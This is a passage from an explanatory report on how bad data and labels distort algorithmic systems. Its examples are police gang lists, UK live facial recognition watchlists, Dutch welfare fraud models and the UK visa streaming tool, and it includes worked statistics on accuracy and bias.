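Federal investigators found unlawful stops, searches and arrests in New Orleans, and the city began using Palantir software in 2012. Officials' presentation slides listed police reports and field interview cards among the software's sources, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned these records. They infer that the software probably used tainted records, partly because it mostly identified young Black men, whom police had disproportionately targeted. The slides are better evidence than this pattern, which Richardson and colleagues acknowledge could have other causes,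 including real differences in who suffers and commits violence. The city ended the contract in 2018.

In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had made unconstitutional, racially biased stops of Latino drivers. The office had no predictive system, but four cities in the county had used or tested one. One of them, Mesa, supplied crime data to PredPol and had access to the sheriff's records through a regional data-sharing platform. The sheriff's records could have reached PredPol this way, but nobody has shown that they did.

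Richardson and colleagues doubt that companies can avoid the problem by using only victims' reports. In New York, some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, which kept the figures for serious crime low. Los Angeles police recorded 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and the error came to light only in 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol. There is no evidence that the software used those entries. If it had, its maps would have sent too few patrols to where the assaults happened.

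### What police say in defence of the lists

Police reply that gang violence is real and that they need to know who is involved, and the audits do not dispute this. California's auditor cites an FBI assessment that gang members commit an average of 48% of violent crime in most jurisdictions, and it found adequate support for the inclusion of 87 of the 100 people it checked. The ICO accepted in its later account, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, that the matrix had a valid purpose. A list with many errors can still be much better than picking names at random.

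The Metropolitan Police also said the matrix "saved lives", but none of the four audits measured whether it did. The closest evidence comes from Los Angeles, where the research firm that helped design LASER credited it with cutting homicides in one area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. LASER combined the list with extra patrols in violent places, so the fall cannot be attributed to the list. The inspector general found that violent crime fell by 5% inside the patrol zones and 4% outside them between 2017 and 2018. The evaluation of Chicago's heat list found no evidence that the list prevented crime.

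Accuracy also matters for the purpose police describe. An investigator wastes time if she follows a CalGang entry to a file that doesn't support it, and a prosecutor who relies on that entry may fail to prove the point in court.

A stronger argument for listing victims is that they may need protection. In the Mayor of London's *Hundreds of young Londoners removed from Met's Gang Violence Matrix*, the police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that the matrix was meant to safeguard people whom gangs exploit as well as to reduce violence. Listing a boy who has been stabbed twice would be correct for a youth worker's purposes, since he may well need protection, but it would be a target error for a housing officer who read the list as a register of gang members. The police could have served both purposes by keeping separate lists, or at least by recording why each person was listed.

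### Why a perfect copy of a bad list scores well

Suppose a developer trains two models to predict who is on a gang list and tests them on 1,000 people. The list includes 100 of these people, 13 of them without adequate support, as in California's sample. None of the other 900 belongs on it. The first model copies the list exactly, and the second flags only the 87 people whose files support their entries.

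| | Accuracy against the list | Accuracy against the files |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the list | 100% | 98.7% |
| Model that flags only supported entries | 98.7% | 100% |

A developer who has only the list will choose the first model and count the second model's 13 corrections as missed gang members. If the list includes a baby recorded as having admitted gang membership, a model that leaves the baby off is scored as wrong.

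Extra inputs can make the copying easier, as they did with the biased admissions scores. A model given hospital or victim records from London, for example, could learn that people who have been stabbed repeatedly are more likely to be on the matrix.

An audit can correct the data used to test a model without correcting the whole list. The developer needs someone independent to check a random sample of entries against the files, and must then score the model on the results. The sample must also include people who are not on the list, so that the audit can detect missing names. A police force could check a watchlist for live facial recognition in the same way.

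### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for data and for accuracy in "high-risk" systems, which include several police uses. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose". Developers must examine where the data came from and look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

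Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must declare the accuracy metrics they used. A model that copied a gang list could score perfectly against that list and satisfy a narrow reading of the article. The duty to explain what the data measure is more likely to expose the problem, because the developer would have to defend the assumption that everyone on the list is a gang member.

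Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. An arrest for robbery might be such a fact, but a note that someone "frequents gang areas" probably isn't. The ban also generally does not cover software that ranks places instead of people.

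The Act regulates AI systems, so a gang list that officers keep by hand is outside its scope. A point system like LASER's, which analysts could calculate from a short checklist, probably is too. Errors in either would come under the Act only when someone used the records to build or run an AI system.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone uses such as policing from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Police forces in the EU therefore do not have to follow the Act's rules on data quality until December 2027, but they must already obey its ban on individual crime prediction, and EU data protection law already requires them to keep accurate records.

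## Live facial recognition and the watchlists it matches

Live facial recognition checks the face of everyone who walks past a street camera against a police watchlist, whereas officers consulted the gang lists in California and London one file at a time. As in Buenos Aires, a false alert is a capability error and a wrong entry on the list is a target error. British forces have published much more about how well the software matches faces than about who is on their lists.

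By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. Garbett (2026) reports in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that London's Metropolitan Police has used it in real operations since 2020.

### From a passing face to a police stop

Each use of the cameras follows the same steps:

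1. Officers draw up a watchlist with a photograph of each person. The software turns every photograph into a face template, a set of numbers that describes the face.
2. A camera films people as they pass, and the software makes a template of each face.
3. The software compares that template with every template on the list and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If the highest score reaches a threshold that the force has set, the software sends an alert with the two pictures.
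5. An officer looks at the pictures, decides whether to stop the person, and then decides what to do next.

Two rates measure how accurately the software matches faces to the watchlist. The true-positive identification rate is the share of listed passers-by whom it recognises, and the false-positive identification rate is the share of unlisted passers-by for whom it gives an alert. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A longer list also produces more false alerts, because it contains more faces that each passer-by could be mistaken for. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) assumes that when false alerts are rare, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many.

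An officer can correct a false alert or make it worse. In February 2024 London's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to a summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents. A mistaken match between brothers is understandable, but the officers had the evidence to correct it within minutes.

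### Ten false alerts in three million faces

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The software gave 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false, and officers made 962 arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003% of faces scanned, or about one in 315,000. As a share of alerts, the rate is 0.48%, or about one in 208. The second rate matters more to someone an officer has just stopped, because it estimates the chance that the software has the wrong person.

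In 2020, by contrast, 87.5% of alerts were false, according to the deployment records that South West Londoner cites. The 2020 figure may be based on very few alerts, since seven false alerts out of eight would give exactly that percentage, but the improvement is still large.

Some of it may have come from the crowds and the lists, because the share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many listed people walk past. In London, about one in every 1,500 faces scanned led to a correct alert, for a total of 2,067. If a crowd of the same size had contained a hundredth as many listed people, the same software would have given about 21 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so about one alert in three would have been wrong.

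Two recent trials had similar false-alert rates but very different numbers of arrests. In Croydon, south London, fixed cameras scanned almost half a million faces and gave one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, which notes that the force had not released its full evaluation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the cameras with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. London's railway police also scanned more than 500,000 faces with one false match, but their trial cost £320,000 and its matches led to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). False alerts cannot explain the difference in arrests, which more likely reflects who was on each force's watchlist and whether those people went where the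 cameras were, though missed faces could also have contributed.

Deployments do not reveal how many faces the software misses. If a wanted man walks past and the software fails to recognise him, nobody learns that he was there. To measure the true-positive rate, researchers have to put volunteers on a watchlist and send them past the cameras.

Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force considers the sample too small to establish a bias, but chance is a weak explanation unless the cameras were in places where a large share of passers-by were Black. If everyone had been equally likely to trigger a false alert and 40% of the crowd had been Black, at least eight of the ten alerts would have involved Black people about 1% of the time. If half the crowd had been Black, the figure would be about 5%.

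The National Physical Laboratory notes that a watchlist's demographic make-up can also affect which groups receive more false alerts. The software most easily confuses people who look alike, so a list with many young Black men gives it more chances to mistake another young Black man for one of them. To tell whether London's ten cases reflect the algorithm, the crowd or the list, an analyst would need to know the make-up of all three.

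The consequences of these ten errors were fairly mild. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, according to the Metropolitan Police. They arrested none of them.

### Two tests of Essex's software

Essex Police has used live facial recognition since August 2024 and has made more than 120 arrests with it. The force commissioned two independent tests of its software, made by Corsight, and the results appeared to conflict.

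For the first test, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were scanning the public. Wilding and Booth describe the results in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than people from other ethnic groups.

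The system misidentified only six people. Four of them were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, there would have been about a 4% chance that four or more of the six were Black. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation.

Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the study. The ICO, the data protection regulator, made the pause public in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), saying that the force had identified potential accuracy and bias risks.

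The National Physical Laboratory's results reached Essex three months after the Cambridge study. The laboratory used video from 2022 in which 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. To measure correct matches, it searched for these participants in a list that combined their photographs with about 180,000 police custody photographs. The custody photographs were split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. To measure false alerts, it removed the participants' photographs and ran the search again, so any alert for a participant had to be wrong.

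| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts in the test | Expected false-alert rate with a list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used in operations, the software recognised Black men on 94% of their walks and white men on 86%. Differences this large across all six groups could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15), so the laboratory called them not statistically significant.

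The two studies disagree less than this suggests. In both, the software was best at recognising Black men. In the laboratory's figures, the gap between Black and white men was 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5. A gap of three standard errors would be strong evidence if someone had planned that comparison in advance, but it is weaker when picked out afterwards as the largest of 15 possible comparisons. The laboratory also points out that more Black volunteers attended on the day the software worked best, at Piccadilly Circus, which would widen the gap even if the algorithm were unbiased.

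Overall, the software recognised about half of the people in the Chelmsford test and 89% in the laboratory's. The laboratory tested in bright weather, used clear photographs taken the same day, and asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The Chelmsford figure may be closer to what Essex could expect on an ordinary day, though the settings of the two tests may have differed too.

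The false alerts reveal little about the average person because so few people triggered them. At a threshold of 55, only three of the 401 volunteers triggered any. The group averages imply that a single Black woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts, triggering them on about half of her walks. She presumably looked like someone among the 180,000 on the watchlist. The system was hardly accurate for her, and she could be stopped repeatedly if she lived near a camera. A shorter watchlist would be less likely to include someone who looked like her.

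At thresholds of 50 and below, false alert rates differed between groups by a statistically significant amount, and Black women had the highest rate. With a watchlist of 18,000 people and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expected a false alert for about one in 375 Black women. It judged this setting inequitable because national guidance suggests that the rate should usually be below one in 1,000. It judged the same threshold equitable with a watchlist of 1,800, because the rate for Black women would fall to about one in 3,700. A force could therefore make an equitable system inequitable just by adding names to its watchlist.

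In its published account, *Live Facial Recognition*, Essex Police states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is true of the laboratory's results at a threshold of 55, which produced too few false alerts to compare groups. But it is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's results at lower thresholds or with the Cambridge researchers' remarks about the four Black people among the six misidentified.

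Essex decided to resume at a threshold of 55. The police chief scientific adviser had advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Corsight told the force that it had reduced the disparity and was working on further improvements. Essex also reviewed its past deployments and found no sign that what happened after an alert differed between groups. It plans to keep monitoring the results.

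### When recognition is a benefit

In the Cambridge finding, the software was better at recognising Black people who were on the watchlist, whereas the usual complaint about facial recognition is that it makes more mistakes with Black faces. Whether the better recognition harms or helps the people recognised depends on why they are on the watchlist.

| Reason for listing | Usual result of a correct alert | How the entry could be wrong |
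|---|---|---|
| A court wants the person | Arrest | The court has withdrawn the warrant, or the photograph shows someone else |
| Police suspect the person of a crime | Arrest or questioning | The suspicion rests on weak evidence |
| The person must obey court conditions | A check, and arrest for a breach | The conditions have ended |
| The person is missing or at risk | Help | The person is already safe |

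If two missing teenagers walk past a camera, the one the software recognises more reliably is more likely to get help. If two men wanted for robbery walk past, the police are more likely to catch the one it recognises more reliably. He has no right to escape, but a man who is not white can fairly object that white men wanted for the same crime escape more often, and so can those men's victims. If neither man should be on the watchlist, more reliable recognition only makes a wrongful stop more likely, as it did for Guillermo Ibarrola in Buenos Aires.

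Errors in the list could easily matter more than this difference in recognition. Suppose that 100 Black men and 100 white men on a watchlist walk past a camera, and that 20 of the Black men and 10 of the white men should not be listed. At the laboratory's recognition rates, the system would wrongly flag about 19 Black men and 9 white men. If it recognised both groups 90% of the time, it would wrongly flag 18 and 9. Equal recognition rates would therefore prevent only about one of the roughly 28 wrongful alerts that correcting the list would prevent.

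A correct alert can also lead to a stop that produces nothing further. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police. At the 2026 carnival they stopped 86 and arrested seven, the Home Office reports. Across both events, more than nine in ten of the people stopped were not arrested for a breach.

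Those stops were not necessarily target errors. If the police put registered offenders on the watchlist to check on them, each stop did what the police intended. In July 2025 an alert in Lewisham led officers to a man whose court order forbade him to hide his internet history. They found a private browsing application in use, and he went to prison. But a list for checking on offenders serves a different purpose from a list of wanted people, and the public should judge it by that purpose.

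London's deployments in the year to September 2025 produced 2,067 correct alerts and fewer than half as many arrests (962). The figures don't show how many of the other alerts led to a stop, a completed check or no contact. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, argues that most of the people the cameras flag are not the serious wanted criminals whom police emphasise. Publishing the result of each correct alert, along with the reason the person was on the watchlist, would help to settle whether that is true.

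### Who is on the lists

Essex Police does not routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists. It says it chooses who goes on them using only crime data and intelligence, without reference to race or other personal characteristics. But those records may still be uneven across groups. The US tax programs did not use race either, yet they audited Black taxpayers more often.

London's watchlists are also hard to examine. In 2024, someone filed a freedom of information request for the age, gender and ethnicity of the people on the watchlists for the ten most recent deployments. The Metropolitan Police replied that it did not hold this information because it deletes each list as soon as practicable, and always within 24 hours of the end of a deployment.

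Deleting a watchlist protects people's privacy, since a list of suspects is dangerous to keep, but it also makes the list hard to audit. A force could solve most of this problem by counting the people on the list by age, ethnicity and reason for listing before deleting their names. It could also let an auditor sample the entries before deletion, as in California.

The force's 2025 annual report adds the ethnicity of the people falsely identified and a breakdown of arrests. These figures help assess the matcher and the results of deployments. They are a poor substitute for information on the whole watchlist, because the people arrested are those who happened to pass a camera, were recognised and gave officers grounds to act.

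Without a count of watchlist entries by age and reason, nobody outside a police force can tell how many children it is searching for or why. A 12-year-old could be on a watchlist because they are missing or because they are suspected of theft, and a parent would probably feel differently about each. The custody photographs that the National Physical Laboratory used roughly matched the ages in London's custody images and included children as young as 12. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised volunteers aged 12 to 20 somewhat less often than those aged 30 to 41, on 87% of their walks compared with 92%.

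The police have a good case that many watchlist entries are sound. Of the 962 people arrested in London, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Someone wanted for missing a court hearing is listed because of a documented event, and the police intend to find him. Such an entry can still contain clerical mistakes, but an officer's prejudice is less likely to affect it than to affect a note about gang membership. Entries based only on police suspicion deserve closer checks.

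The Metropolitan Police reports that more than 1,000 of the over 1,400 people arrested through live facial recognition since its use began were later charged or cautioned. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the whole watchlist, because it leaves out people officers stopped but didn't arrest, and some of those wanted by the courts would already have been charged before their arrest.

Police also defend their choice to put the cameras where there is more crime. The High Court accepted evidence that the force chooses these places using crime data, intelligence and operational experience, not by how many people pass. This is a reasonable way to protect likely victims, but it means that uneven crime records can affect whose faces the cameras scan, even if every entry on the watchlist is correct.

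According to the Home Office, the force reported that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

Officers' judgement matters more directly when they choose individual people to scan. In South Wales, ethnic minority people made up about 7% of the population but 24% of the people officers selected for facial recognition checks in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This comparison is crude because the people officers meet on patrol may differ in ethnic make-up from the population as a whole.

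### Bias in the national database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime to identify someone recorded by a security camera or a phone. This is called retrospective facial recognition. The software searches the Police National Database, which has more than 16.5 million facial records, and lists the most similar pictures. According to POST, an operator checks them before passing a possible match to investigators.

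In December 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO, disclosed that it had only just learned of a historical bias in the database's algorithm. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

This bias is a capability error. The software is supposed to find pictures of the person in the camera footage, and police inspectors say it wrongly suggests people from ethnic minorities more often. A better algorithm can fix that. The Home Office has tested a replacement that it describes as highly accurate and free of bias, and police forces can start to introduce it in 2027. In Essex, by contrast, the disputed finding was that the software recognised some groups too well relative to others, and the effect of that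 depended on the watchlist.

The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that police were confident their training and established practices protected the public from this bias. The government still asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In November 2026 the inspectors reported that investigators did not always check possible matches well enough before acting on them. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that needed further inquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people.

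These failures can turn a wrong suggestion into an arrest. Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, because the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

The inspectors also found target errors in the database, which still held custody images that police should have deleted. The High Court ruled in 2012 that keeping such images was unlawful because police treated people without convictions the same as people with them. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*, the biometrics commissioner later warned that police could still use millions of these pictures for facial recognition. A more accurate algorithm would not remove anyone from the database. If police kept the picture of a woman who was cleared years ago, the software can still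 flag her as a suspect whenever it finds a close enough resemblance.

The inspection covered only retrospective searches, so it doesn't show that live watchlists contain pictures due for deletion. Someone with an old custody photograph goes on a live watchlist only if an officer chooses to add them. The ICO audited police forces and found compliance inconsistent overall, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It told forces to keep clear records of what personal information they use and where it comes from, and to make sure that images for retrospective searches come from appropriate sources.

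### The court ruling and the planned law

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to London's policy by Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The policy allows live facial recognition in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person is likely to be present. It also limits who may go on a watchlist and requires an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate.

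The claimants argued that these rules still left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In *Bridges*, an earlier case about South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal had objected to the lack of clear criteria on both points. Page, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls the London case the second major challenge of this kind in England and Wales. This time the judges found the rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

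The judges did not check any watchlist entries or decide whether the technology works well. They refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness because the reports had no bearing on whether the policy was lawful. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its statutory equality duty. The judges considered concerns about discrimination, but the evidence before them did not persuade them that these made the policy unlawful. A force with lawful rules for its list can still make mistakes when applying them. LBC reported that both claimants said they would try to challenge the ruling.

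The force's response to the case relied mainly on the matcher's accuracy. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* cites independent tests that found the system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds London uses, typically 0.64 and never below 0.6. These thresholds are not comparable with Essex's 55 because London had a different company's software tested.

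As of December 2026, British police use facial recognition under a mix of general laws, with no statute devoted to it. In November, after a public consultation, the government announced plans for one. Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a new independent body would monitor compliance and enforce standards. If a force refused to comply, the body could seek a court injunction to stop it from using the technology. The Home Office also promised a legal code of practice and independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

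William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, responded on 17 November, before the plans had reached Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked what powers and resources the new body would have, and which safeguards the law itself would contain. He wanted the body to be able to audit and inspect police forces.

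Those audit powers would matter for the watchlists because the promised bias tests cover only the face matching. To catch wrong entries, the new body would need to see the lists before forces delete them, and the files each entry is based on.

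## Benefits and visa scoring built on past investigations

A watchlist names people the police have already decided to look for. Welfare offices and visa departments use scores earlier, to decide whose files to examine more closely. Dutch cities and the British government have built such scores from the results of past checks.

### Rotterdam's fraud scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their predicted risk of fraud and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to send in bank statements. Others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an examination of the system. The city had given them the model and accidentally included the training data, without its labels. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*,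 by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how they tested the system.

The labels, "yes fraud" or "no fraud", came from the city's past investigations. The city had picked some of the people it investigated at random. It had investigated others because of anonymous tips, "theme" investigations of a group such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, or high scores from the model itself.

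Mixing these sources can create a false pattern even if every investigator is fair. Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, and that investigators find a breach in 50% of cases that began with a tip and in 20% of theme investigations. If 60% of the women in the data but only 20% of the men came from tips, 38% of the women and 26% of the men would have a fraud label. Braun and colleagues describe this mechanism but could not tell which groups it affected in Rotterdam.

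The training data also represented the city's claimants poorly. About half of the people in it had a fraud label, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age had nearly three times the influence of any other input, and the model gave young people higher scores.

To find out which traits raised a score, the journalists made copies of the training data that differed in only one trait, such as one copy where everyone was a man and another where everyone was a woman. They compared how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of the original data. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cutoff, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.

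Parents made up almost 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group. Giving everyone one child raised the share of people scoring above the threshold by a factor of only 1.09, so most of the difference came from factors associated with parenthood, such as past relationships. Combinations of traits had larger effects. When the journalists gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the threshold, over five times as many as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

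The model was not good at finding fraud, which is a capability error. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means the success rate rose from 21% to about 32%, then 1,000 investigations would find about 315 people who had broken a rule instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy results, called the model "essentially random guessing".

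It is harder to say how much target error there was. Without the labels, the journalists could not check whether high-scoring women had broken the rules as often as high-scoring men. Even the labels would not have been conclusive, because they reflected how the city had chosen its cases. The random sample was better evidence, and the city could have used it to test the model on any group with enough people in it.

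The label may also have been too broad. Rotterdam told the journalists that it wanted to find unreported changes in people's finances or living situation before those people ran up large debts. A "fraud" label that covers all such changes groups someone who forgot to mention a new flatmate with someone who hid a salary.

Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model selected too many people from particular groups, but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that some of the data risked producing biased results, according to the Pulitzer Center. It accepted the journalists' overall findings and said that no such model could be completely free from bias.

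### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias from its model, Smart Check, before using it on anyone. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

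The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation worthy" or not. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that let staff follow its reasoning.

The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and both approved. The Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, objected in 2022 that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

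The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications that it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
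| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on most of these measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The results differ by measure because the two groups were labeled investigation worthy at different rates. Those rates, inferred from the figures, were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. With a gap like that, making an imperfect model fairer on one measure usually makes it less fair on another.

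Amsterdam wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations, so it chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of each whole group. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

To reduce the gap, the city made some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 investigation-worthy cases. Swapping the two weights for the remaining applicants brings them to 50 in each group too. The weighted data then show no overall link between nationality and the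 label, so the trained model is less likely to rely on facts that reveal nationality.

After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city didn't notice because it had not tested for parenthood.

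### Why the pilot failed

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

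Flagging too many people was a capability error, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A score learned from the training data therefore greatly overstates an ordinary applicant's risk.

Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of live applicants really needed investigating, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. In the training data, a score of 0.56 meant that the odds of needing investigation were 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying by 7/93 gives the odds for a live applicant with the same score, about 0.096 to 1, or a 9% chance. To flag only people who were more likely than not to need investigating, the city would have had to raise the cut-off to 0.93, which it could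 have done without retraining the model.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gap of 22% or more in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The reweighting may also have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which might have settled the question.

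More testing of the same kind would not have revealed a target error. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. They were also selective labels, since they came only from people it had chosen to investigate. The reweighting balanced the labels between nationalities but did not involve checking whether any of them were right.

The bias tests also relied on investigators' judgement, which could have made the bias seem to reverse. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants from groups of equal size, and 40 of those flagged in each group have done nothing wrong. If investigators are harsher with non-Dutch applicants and find fault with 10 of the innocent ones, the test will count 40 wrongful flags for the Dutch group and 30 for the non-Dutch group. It would show a bias against Dutch applicants, although the model treated both groups the same and the investigators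 were unfair to non-Dutch applicants. There is no evidence that this happened in Amsterdam, but the pilot's results could not rule it out.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the aim itself. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Even people already on benefits in Britain missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025-26 through their own mistakes, compared with £6.8 billion overpaid because of fraud, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

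### Visa refusals that counted against later applicants

The UK Home Office's "streaming tool" rated visa applications green, amber or red. Caseworkers were supposed to spend more time on red applications and had to justify any approval of one to a more senior officer. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that applicants of certain "suspect" nationalities automatically got a red rating. For other applicants, nationality could be one factor among others in the rating.

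A nationality could get onto the suspect list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included overstaying a visa, working without permission and having a visa application refused. A refusal is an official's decision rather than something the traveller did, so counting refusals as evidence of risk is a target error if the Home Office wanted to know which visitors would break the rules.

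The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court. It argued that the tool created a feedback loop, in which nationalities on the suspect list had more applications refused, and those refusals justified keeping the nationalities on it, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020).

Such a loop can occur without a model that learns. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally reliable, caseworkers refuse 10% of applications after an ordinary check and 20% after a red rating, and any country with a refusal rate above 15% goes on the list. If only one country starts on the list, it will stay on and the other will stay off. The starting list alone determines this outcome, whereas chance determined which area got ahead in the urn model of patrols.

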